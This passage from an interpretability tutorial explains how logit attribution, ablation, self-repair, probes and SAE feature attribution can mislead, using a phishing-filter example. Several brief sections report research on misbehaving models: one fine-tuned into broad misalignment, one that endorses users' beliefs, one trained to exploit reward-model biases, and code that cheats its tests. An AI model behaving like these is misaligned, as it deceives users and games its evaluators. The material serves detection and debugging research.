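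The relay is the reverse case, since it writes nothing towards either label but later components depend on its output to produce their +1.5. Relays must be common, because the readout uses only the last position of the prompt. Everything the model computes at the tokens of the suspicious link therefore has a direct contribution of exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in early layers, which contributed almost nothing directly but had large total effects when removed.

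### The GELU-4L study

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced a case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers. They measured how much of one vector, b, is present in another, a:

projection ratio = (a · b) / |b|²

A ratio of 1 means all of b is present in a, 0 means none of it is, and a negative ratio means a has a component in the opposite direction to b. They took b to be the output of attention head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero) and a to be the residual stream at successive points. On 300 random samples of the training data, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the next layer. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

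Six of the eight heads in layer 2 together removed a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output, and between 70% and 113% in the middle half of cases. To check that these heads were reacting to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the values the heads read. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12.

To see how this erasure affects direct logit attribution, the researchers took the margin between the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 samples. L0H2's contribution to this margin had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the six erasing heads' contribution that depended on L0H2. For each logit that L0H2 appeared to add, those heads removed about 0.61 on average. This is less than the 91% erased from the whole vector, perhaps because the share erased along one direction can differ from the share erased overall.

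Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which the attribution would mislead. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors lined up with L0H2's output and wrote a prompt for each that made it the natural next token:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
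| The start of a method in a Python class | double underscore | get | 3.02 |
| A sentence about a Seventh-day Adventist church | Church | church | 0.94 |

Direct attribution gave L0H2 a sizeable contribution in favour of the right token in all four cases. The researchers then replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and its contribution hardly changed. Those texts contain no evidence for "bottom" over "top", so its contribution can't have depended on the sentence about the cupboard. For comparison, they repeated the test on the head with the largest direct contribution on each prompt, and those contributions changed drastically.

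L0H2's contribution is therefore misleading for two reasons. First, it is nearly the same for any text, like that of the phishing prompt's instruction feature, so subtracting an average would remove it from the chart. Second, later heads erase most of it, and subtracting an average would not reveal this if the contribution varied from text to text. Because the study covers one head in a very small model and the researchers chose the prompts to produce the problem, it shows that direct attribution can be badly wrong but not how often this happens.

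### Erasure in larger models

Erasure seems to be widespread in larger models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of adjacent layers in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and was absent from GPT-2 and Phi.

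When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition depends on the output itself. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others. These measurements concern whole output vectors, and the direction from "No" to "Yes" is only one of thousands, so they don't show how much of a contribution to a margin later layers would cancel.

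In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) directly measured how much individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models contributed to a logit. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. For a net of +1 logit, that would be about +8 from some components and −7 from others. Oskin attributes these opposing contributions mostly to maintaining the residual stream, which doesn't necessarily involve erasing any particular component's output. Some of them would also cancel in the margin between two logits.

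### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues had already noticed compensation in GPT-2 small. When they removed the heads that copy the right name, backup heads took over. McGrath and colleagues studied compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and recorded the logit of the model's top prediction.

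For most layers and prompts, total effects were smaller than direct contributions. The researchers had expected them to be at least as large, because removing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. Instead, later layers partly compensated for the loss. When attention layer 18 was removed, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, and some late MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation followed direct contribution most closely at attention layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance.

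DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model's compensation must therefore have some cause other than dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of its training data. They define self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to a logit and the amount the logit falls when the head is removed. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

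Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in several model families, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so that removing the head helped. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms:

- Removing a head usually shrinks the final state, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the logits that remain. This offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, although they treat the figure as a rough indication.
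- A few neurons had been working against the head and did so less after its removal. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron for one head made up for at least 10% of its contribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

Backup heads are hard to find in advance. In GPT-2 small's name-completion task, removing the three main name-copying heads changes the margin by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of the intact model. It therefore ablates each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and looks for heads whose effect grows. With this method, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

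### Self-repair in recent models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied how compensation changes with model size. They removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models until the lost direct contributions added up to 0.5 logits. The margin rose by about 0.05 logits in the smallest model, which has 410 million parameters, and fell by about 0.38 logits in the largest, which has 12 billion.

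One reason is that the small model has more suppression to reduce. Its suppression heads, which lower the logit of the predicted name, normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin, compared with 0.2 in the largest model, and they subtract less when there is less to suppress. On this task, direct contributions are therefore a better guide to total effects in the larger models. But the 12-billion-parameter model still compensates to some extent. In a separate test, preventing its backup heads from adjusting increased the damage by about 0.30 logits.

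Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used a task much closer to the phishing filter. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, and the score was the margin between the two answers. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect. Instead of simply removing these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their activation by degrees and measured how much other parts of the model supported the answer:

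support from part r = own + γ × λ

λ is 1 at the core neuron's normal activation, −1 at its activation on the opposite version of the statement, and 0 halfway between. "Own" is the support that r gives when λ is 0. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight because it opposes the core neuron's signal.

Suppose a counterweight has an own value of +0.2 and a γ of −1.0. Its support is −0.8 normally, +0.2 at the halfway point and +1.2 when the signal is reversed. An analyst who neutralises the core neuron would report 1.0 logits of self-repair, and one who reverses it would report 2.0, although the underlying relationship is the same. Setting an activation to zero or to its average gives a different λ for each statement, so the measured self-repair depends partly on the choice of reference value.

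Of the 81 parts that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a reliably positive γ. They conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. That would make many cases of apparent compensation closer to erasure. However, they chose parts that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so this count doesn't show how common counterweights are in general.

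A component's total effect also depends on the state of the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two experiments. One replaces a component's output in the original run with its output on an altered prompt, and the other puts its original output into the run on the altered prompt. If the component has an active backup, the first experiment can show almost no effect while the second shows a large one.

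When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the experiments ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (correlation 0.996), but for one version of the name-completion task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. A copy of the phishing email that contains the bank's real address is therefore a better comparison than an entirely different message.

### Direct attribution as a first screen

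The usual defence of direct attribution is that it takes little compute and is exact for the model's last step. One run gives every component's contribution. Ablation needs another run for each component, which means 144 runs per email for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete causal account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs, because their effects aren't necessarily additive. An analyst can instead use direct attribution to shortlist components and then ablate only those.

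Using direct attribution to shortlist components for ablation can work well. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared direct attribution with ablation of the same heads and found strong agreement on its own test items. But ablating the shortlist only catches components that look more important than they are. It misses relays, which affect the output only through later components, because their direct contribution is zero and they never make the shortlist.

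The defence is strongest when little computation follows the component. The features in the phishing chart come from the final state, where only the normalisation is left, so no later layer can erase or replace them. Any earlier erasure is already reflected in that state. In the earlier example, removing the urgency features from it had a total effect of 1.5, close to their contribution of 1.6.

For components further back, how closely direct contribution matches total effect depends heavily on depth. Oskin found that an output written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction at the readout, while one written in the last third of the network can keep up to eight tenths. McGrath and colleagues found that the last few layers had only direct effects. But the two measures can still differ for components in the last third. McGrath and colleagues found the closest link between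 direct contribution and compensation at layer 23 of 32, and Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the final MLP layer that offset the heads just before it.

Even an accurate contribution from a late layer may not decide the answer. A contribution of +2.0 is decisive when the margin is 1.5, but not when it is 17.8. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studied models that wrote a wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct mathematics. In all five models tested causally, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, the wrong sign came mostly from late MLP layers. Subtracting a single direction corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B's integration problems. The same intervention corrected almost none of Phi-4's errors, because about 15 of its layers supported the wrong sign, with a median margin of 17.8 logits.

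### The input-swap test

Janiak and colleagues' test with unrelated texts is easy to adapt. The analyst keeps the instruction to the model and replaces the phishing email with, say, 300 other emails of the same length. For each email, they save the component's output at the last position and calculate that output's direct contribution using the phishing email's normalisation scale.

Suppose a head contributes +1.2 on the phishing email and a median of +1.1 on the other emails. Only about 0.1 of its contribution is specific to this email, so it would be wrong to credit the +1.2 to urgent wording. The instruction must stay the same across emails because, if the analyst replaced the whole prompt, a head that responded only to the word "phishing" in the instruction would seem to respond to the email.

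A large drop in the contribution shows that it depends on the email, but later layers may still erase it. The analyst should therefore also insert the swapped outputs into the original run, one at a time, and let the later layers recompute. This is in line with Janiak and colleagues' advice to combine direct attribution with interventions that capture indirect effects. The results can be read as follows:

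| Direct contribution after the swap | Margin after rerunning later layers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | The component does much the same for any email |
| Falls | Falls by a similar amount | The contribution reaches the answer largely intact |
| Falls | Hardly changes | Erasure or compensation |
| About the same | Falls | The component works through later ones |

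If the contribution falls but the margin hardly changes, the analyst can compare the later components' contributions before and after the swap. Negative contributions that shrink towards zero suggest erasure, and contributions that grow from near zero suggest a backup.

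## Features that predict the answer and features the model uses

Ablations and input swaps need extra runs of the model, so analysts often begin with data they already have: feature activations for many emails, and the model's answers. Suppose a feature for misspelled words is active in 60% of the emails that the model flags as phishing and in 5% of the rest. An analyst could make three different claims about it:

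| Claim | Test | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The feature goes along with the answer | Compare its activation in flagged and unflagged emails | Active in 60% and 5% |
| A probe gives it weight | Train a probe to predict the answer and look at its weights | Among the ten largest weights |
| Changing it changes the answer | Remove it and rerun the later layers | The margin falls by 0.02 on average |

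All three results can be true at once. Perhaps badly spelled emails usually contain suspicious links too, and the model responds only to the links. The misspelling feature would then predict the answer well but have almost no effect on it.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues tested in 2021 whether a model uses a property that its representations encode. They used a probe to find the direction that encoded the property, removed that direction from the representations, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

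### What a probe's weights describe

A linear probe's score splits into feature contributions in the same way as the margin. If the probe has weights w, then apart from a constant and the reconstruction error,

probe score = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

The only difference is the direction. The margin uses u, which comes from the unembedding matrix the model uses to produce its answer, while the probe uses w, which researchers fit to labels and the model never uses. If the misspelling feature has an activation of 3.0 and w·d is 0.8, it contributes +2.4 to the probe's score. That figure is exact, but it explains the probe's score rather than the model's answer. The same feature contributes nothing directly to the margin if its direction d is at right angles to u.

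Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated per-feature contributions for two fixed safety probes, one on Gemma 3 4B and one on Llama 3.1 8B. They changed the context or formatting of a request and divided the resulting change in the probe's score among SAE features. Features whose activations changed most consistently contributed about twice as much, on average, as features with the largest probe weights. A feature with a large weight doesn't change the score if its activation stays the same. Mei and Ma also note that restoring a feature's original value in the probe's input can correct the probe's error, but doesn't change the language model's activations or output.

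A probe's weights also depend on how the probe is trained. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to tell true statements from false ones, with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy was always between 98% and 100%. But of the 30 features that mattered most to the probe without a penalty, about 23 stayed in the top 30 with a mild penalty and only about 4 with the strongest one. The language model was the same throughout, so a list of "the features behind the classification" taken from one of these probes would partly reflect the penalty.

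A probe can be highly accurate without having found the property it was meant to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category might be recognising individual words instead. Similarly, a phishing probe for the mail filter might be detecting the word "account". One check is to give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict those labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first may have just memorised words.

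An analyst also can't tell which of two properties matters more to a model by comparing their probes' accuracy. In *Beyond Decodability*, probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. This difference doesn't imply that speaker identity accounts for more of the model's activations, let alone that it has more effect on the model's output.

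### A True/False probe in Gemma-2-9B

Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the features a probe weights most are the ones that affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and instructed it to answer incorrectly. The margin was the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". For the main experiment they used a different probe, a "truth direction" from earlier work, which doesn't require choosing a penalty. This probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly at layer 20.

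They ranked that layer's 16,384 SAE features by alignment with the probe, |w·d|, and separately by the absolute gradient of the margin with respect to each feature's activation. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The rankings are therefore related, but the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

The researchers then removed groups of features and let the later layers recompute. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and measured flips on the other half, the rates were 12.2% for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The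 shared features still flipped the most answers, but their advantage over the probe-only features was much smaller.

A further comparison used 16 features in every group and averaged the results over five samples of statements:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and alignment with the probe | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
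| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features with the steepest gradients flipped no more answers than the best-aligned ones, so the gradient's ranking is no better than the probe's by this measure. Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is. The margin may be very sensitive to a feature that is inactive on these statements, and removing that feature changes nothing.

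Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective group of features with the probe, without using gradients. They looked for a small set of features whose products zᵢ(w·dᵢ) reproduced the probe's score. Only 3 of the resulting 16 were among the 16 features best aligned with the probe. So a probe can help find features that the model uses, provided the analyst multiplies alignment by activation. It helped that the probe's direction affects the model's answer. Removing that direction from layer 20 flipped 18.1% of answers, only slightly more than removing the 16 features did. With a probe whose direction has no effect on the output, the same procedure would presumably find features that affect only the probe's score.

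Tiwari and colleagues interpret the 12.1% for the shared features as about two-thirds of the direction's effect. But removing those features changed the probe's score by only about 5%, which suggests that they influence the answer largely through other directions.

The flips are also weak evidence about deception. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards the word "True", whether or not it is the right answer. Because both rankings ignore signs, a longer list can include features that push towards "False". The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126.

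The study covers one model, one layer and one main probe. It also examined a second probe, for code that cheats its tests, but stopped before testing the model's behaviour. Only 26% of that probe's score came from the SAE's reconstruction, and the other 74% came from the reconstruction error. Removing the probe's top features changed about a third of its classifications on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations. An analyst should therefore calculate the remainder for a probe's score, just as for a margin, before interpreting the features.

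### What observed emails leave open

More data would not necessarily have solved the problem. Suppose urgent wording and suspicious links always occur together in the company's mail. Let a = 1 if an email has urgent wording and b = 1 if it has a suspicious link, with 0 for absence. The margin is 2.0 for emails with both and −0.7 for emails with neither. Many formulas fit these observations perfectly:

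| Possible formula for the margin | Effect of removing only urgent wording |
|---|---|
| −0.7 + 2.7a | −2.7 |
| −0.7 + 1.6a + 1.1b | −1.6 |
| −0.7 + 2.7b | 0 |
| −0.7 − 1.0a + 3.7b | +1.0 |

The second row matches the contributions in the phishing chart, but the observed emails are equally consistent with the other three, because the formulas differ only by multiples of (a − b), which is zero for every email the company has received. Correlations, differences between group averages and probe weights are all calculated from these same emails, so they come out the same under all four formulas and can't establish even the sign of the effect.

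*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose any function from activations to outputs fits the data, and an intervention moves the activations, on average, partly in a direction along which the observed activations never vary. Adding a term that is zero on all the observed data but slopes in that direction can make the intervention's effect any number without changing the fit.

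The condition is easy to meet with few prompts, because the differences between n activations span at most n − 1 dimensions and a language model's activations have thousands. Guo and colleagues' evaluation groups contained at most 11 prompts each, so almost all of a typical intervention lay outside the dimensions the data covered. The proof no longer applies if the activations vary in every direction. It also concerns only what the observations can establish on their own, and someone who has the model can compute its gradients or run the intervention.

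Even when the proof doesn't apply, a probe can predict the wrong effect. Guo and colleagues compare the change that a linear probe predicts with the first-order effect, the estimate from the gradient. They split the difference exactly into three parts, each of which has a simple cause:

- **Features that move together.** In the example above, a probe that sees only urgent wording gives it 2.7 logits, because it also gets the credit for the links. Guo and colleagues' own example is starker. A model stores the same number twice and uses only the second copy. A probe on the first copy predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0.
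- **Curved responses.** Suppose the margin is flat for activations near 0 and near 3, and rises by 3 logits in between. If every email is at one end or the other, the probe finds a slope of 1, while the gradient at every email is 0.
- **Activations that vary with sensitivity.** Suppose half of the emails have an activation of 4 and a slope of 1, and the other half have 0 for both. The average activation is 2 and the average slope is 0.5, which suggests that removing the feature lowers the margin by 1. The actual average fall is 2.

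The curved response shows that the gradient is not always the better predictor. Lowering the activation from 3 to 0 would lower the margin by 3 logits, as the probe predicts, but the gradient would not indicate this drop.

### Gradients compared with real interventions

To find out which estimate does better in practice, Guo and colleagues tested four models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B) on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. They selected features with a statistical importance score, then compared two estimates of each feature's effect on the log-probability of the correct answer, the gradient-based effect and the probe coefficient (the effect that a probe on that feature implies). The typical gradient-based effect was 2.8% to 4.6% of the coefficient, depending on the model.

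When the researchers added a small amount of a feature's direction to the activations, the change in output typically matched the gradient's estimate to within 0.1%. For features chosen for their large probe coefficients, the measured effect was less than 1% of what the coefficient implied.

Removing a feature completely is a harder test because it is a larger change. Where removal had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. Random guessing would get 50%, but the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe made many of those. Its low scores are partly due to its reading only the last position of the prompt, since many features were active only at earlier positions. For GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted practically no effect for about a third of the selected features even though the gradient showed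 one.

Gradients were also better at identifying the feature with the largest steering effect. Across the four models, the gradient-based score ranked that feature first among the candidates in 16 of 28 comparisons, the statistical importance score in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. The steering strength in these comparisons equaled the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the real effect differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half for most features.

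One of Guo and colleagues' examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B continues with "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9%. Removing the feature with the highest importance score made hardly any difference. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, so that feature had been lowering it. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it only illustrates them.

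These successes are compatible with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that the features with the steepest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers, because Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of removing a feature by multiplying its gradient by its activation, not from the gradient alone. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) used the same product for a classifier that predicts from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. On 30 notes, it ranked features almost exactly as removing them one by one did (rank correlation 0.976). That model is much smaller than current language models, and the features came from its middle or late layers, so there was less computation between the features and the output to make the estimate inaccurate.

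A feature that passes a removal test can still be poor evidence. Mu and Chen's classifiers can pick up on templates, separators and standard phrases, which correlate with mortality because of how a hospital writes its notes. A removal test would confirm that the model uses such a feature. The mail filter might rely on an oversized login button because most of the fraudulent emails in its training data had one. A removal test would show that the button matters to the model, but the company would need data on real emails to learn whether the button is good evidence of fraud.

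### Selecting features from paired completions

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used first-order attribution to search for the features behind bad behaviour. Their SAEs typically had about two million features, and testing each one with a separate run would have taken too much compute. The first model they studied had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, which made it misbehave in unrelated conversations too.

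They took prompts that sometimes led to acceptable answers and sometimes to bad ones, and collected 35 pairs, each with one answer of each kind to the same prompt. For every feature and every token of the prompt, they calculated

score = (slope of the completion's log-probability along the feature) × (the feature's value − its average value)

A feature's score is large if the feature is unusually active and increasing its activation would make the completion more likely. The analysis averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the acceptable answer's score from the bad answer's, and averaged the differences over the pairs. Anything that favours both answers equally cancels out, as in a margin.

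When this procedure is applied to a yes/no classifier, the paired completions are "Yes" and "No", and the difference between their log-probabilities is the margin. The difference between a feature's scores for the two completions is therefore the first-order attribution of the margin, measured against the feature's average. For example, if the account-closure feature's value is 5 above average and the slope of the margin with respect to that feature is 0.2, the feature scores +1.0.

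Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept the 100 highest-scoring features and tested them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model generates text. They suppressed each feature in the misbehaving model and strengthened it in a well-behaved one, then used GPT-5 to grade the new answers. This check is useful because it doesn't rely on the gradient, which can miss the effect of a large change.

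The comparison set was the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by attribution than of these could reduce or cause misbehaviour, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same in a test using 148 pairs of answers on a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. However, the two selection methods differ in more than their use of gradients. Attribution contrasts two answers from a single model, while the other method contrasts two models, so some of the improvement may come from the pairing rather than from the gradients.

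The same feature came first in both cases and had the strongest steering effect, increasing general misbehaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. It activated most on long political arguments, but the words it promoted included "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text. A label based only on the activating passages, such as "political commentary", would have missed the aggressive tone that made the feature important.

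Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, which is weaker than showing that it did so in a particular case. If adding the account-closure direction while the model processes a harmless bank letter makes it answer "Yes", the feature can trigger the filter. To find out whether the feature triggered it for the phishing email, the analyst has to remove the direction while the model processes that email. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly distinguish gradients, which find features that could cause a completion, from attribution, which looks for active features that did. They recommend calculating attribution on answers the model wrote itself.

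### Can a ranking of correlated features be stable?

Correlated features cause a further problem even if the analyst measures every effect correctly, because two equally accurate models can rely on them to different degrees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can then have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
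- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training procedure might have produced.
- **Complete:** it decides the order of every pair.

To prove this, suppose training with one random seed produces model A, which relies more on urgent wording, and training with another produces model B, which relies more on links. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say urgent wording. If the ranking is stable, it must also put urgent wording first for model B. But to be faithful to model B, it must put links first, which is a contradiction.

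The argument is valid, but it depends less on correlation than the paper suggests. It requires only two models that rank the features in opposite orders. Correlation makes such models likely, because a model can use either feature in place of the other, but the features must also be about equally important. In Caraker and colleagues' tests on breast cancer data, two measures of cell-nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%.

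The conflict doesn't really require completeness either. With faithfulness defined as above, a stable ranking would have to put urgent wording first to match model A and links first to match model B. It can't do both, even if it leaves other pairs undecided, and a tie matches neither model. Caraker and colleagues' solution of allowing ties works only under a weaker standard of faithfulness, where the ranking must never contradict a model's order but may leave features tied. Under that standard, the conflict requires all three properties, so giving up completeness resolves it.

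They propose training many models with different seeds, averaging the size of each feature's attribution, and reporting a tie or a group total where the order remains uncertain. The number of models depends on the gap between the two features' average attributions and on the spread, which is the standard deviation of the difference between them from model to model:

chance that a single model reverses the average order ≈ Φ(−gap / spread)

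Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is 0.1 logits and the spread is 0.5, a single model has a 42% chance of reversing the order. With a gap of 1.0, the chance is about 2%. To reduce this chance to 5%, the analyst needs about 2.7 × (spread / gap)² models, or 68 for a gap of 0.1.

The problem is common in the settings that Caraker and colleagues studied most, tabular data and tree-based models. In 68% of 77 public datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of retrained models. In a simulated lending system, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. The evidence for language models is much more limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five different seeds and found that the order of 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs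 was unstable. They call this test preliminary, and it used attention weights, which are not contributions to the output.

The theorem also concerns all the models that training might produce, while a mail administrator usually wants to know about the one that is running. Caraker and colleagues agree that a single fixed model has a reproducible ranking. Averaging across models would be a mistake for the administrator's purpose, because the average describes the training procedure and may not fit any individual model.

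### Separating urgent wording from suspicious links

The company can separate the two kinds of evidence by writing the emails that it never receives. The analyst takes the phishing email and makes one copy with neutral wording, one with the bank's real address in place of the suspicious link, and one with both changes. The results for the two models might be:

| Version of the email | Margin, model A | Margin, model B |
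|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording and suspicious link | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Urgent wording only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Suspicious link only | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Neither | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The company's usual mail contains only emails with both urgent wording and a link, or with neither, and the two models give identical outputs on these. In model A, urgent wording adds 1.6 logits and the link adds 1.1. In model B, they add 0.8 and 1.9. If the filter blocks only emails with a margin above 0.5, a fraudster can get past model A by writing calmly and past model B by hiding the link. Reporting the two features as tied would hide the weakness of whichever model the company uses.

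The edited emails show what each model does. The models still differ, so the analyst should not apply model A's ranking to model B and should repeat the test after every update. The total for the two kinds of evidence is 2.7 logits in both models. That total is safer to carry over than the ranking, but the ordinary mail guarantees it only for emails that have both kinds of evidence or neither. Effects in real models may also not add up as neatly as they do here, so it is worth including the version with both changes.

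Editing the text has another advantage over removing features. If urgent wording and suspicious links also appeared almost always together in the SAE's training data, the dictionary might have a single feature for the combination. Removing that feature would remove both kinds of evidence, and the administrator could not work out which kind the model needed from any division of the margin among the dictionary's features.

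## What contributions can and cannot show about mechanism

In the phishing chart, urgent wording contributes +1.6 logits to a margin of 2.0. It is natural to conclude that the model flagged the email partly because its wording was urgent, but this depends on four premises:

1. The contributions add up to the margin.
2. The features in the urgent-wording category respond to urgent wording.
3. The urgent wording in this email activated them.
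4. With calmer wording, the margin would fall accordingly, here by about 1.6 logits.

If all four are true, the conclusion is reasonable. The chart itself is evidence only for the first.

### Support for each premise

The first premise always holds once the chart includes the remainder, even if the features are meaningless, so it does little for the conclusion.

The second premise depends on the features' labels, which usually come from the passages that activate them and may not match their effect on the output. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt. One of Goodfire's most influential features activated on the larger years in lists of dates, which suggested the label "later year". When the researchers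 varied the starting year, however, the feature promoted much the same numbers each time, mostly those above 60, so it could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire suggests that the comparison between years may emerge only when many features act together.

Labellers can also mistake a feature that represents evidence for one that represents the conclusion. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied two-digit addition, where they could check every feature against all 10,000 possible addition problems. From example texts alone, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for one for sums that end in 5, because a 5 follows in both cases. Similarly, a feature for threats and a feature for "this is a fraud" would activate on many of the same emails.

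Even a correct label doesn't show what activated a feature on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. In ordinary text, one feature activated almost only on passages about those biases. But it activated on all 100 short questions and statements tested in chat format, regardless of subject, and on only one of them without that format. If an urgent-wording feature responded to the prompt's format or instruction in the same way, the input-swap test would reveal it.

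The last premise is a prediction about a different email. Backups and erasure can make the change in the logit smaller than the contribution, but inactive features can make it larger. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A suppressed feature contributes zero, so it has no bar in the chart even if the answer depends on it being inactive.

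Suppose the threat to close the account suppresses a feature for routine bank correspondence that would otherwise contribute −1.5. Rewriting the threat would remove its +1.6 contribution and restore the −1.5, lowering the margin by 3.1. Measuring contributions against their averages for ordinary mail would reveal the missing −1.5.

### Two models with the same contributions

Two hypothetical mail filters have the same readout and the same dictionary of features. In the "wording model", attention heads carry information about the threat and the deadline to the last position, where it activates the urgent-wording features. In the "sender model", an early layer recognises the display name "Account Protection Desk" from earlier frauds. Later layers then activate features that usually go with fraud, including the same urgent-wording features.

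The sender model's behaviour is plausible because a language model learns to predict text, and threats and deadlines become more likely once an email looks fraudulent. If nearly all emails from such senders are urgent, the passages that activate these features will also be urgent, and a labeller will probably label the features "urgent wording" in both models.

On the phishing email, the two models arrive at exactly the same final state. Suppose also that the edits below affect only the urgent-wording features, and that the normalisation scale stays fixed:

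| Measurement | Wording model | Sender model |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the urgent-wording features | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Margin for the original email | 2.0 | 2.0 |
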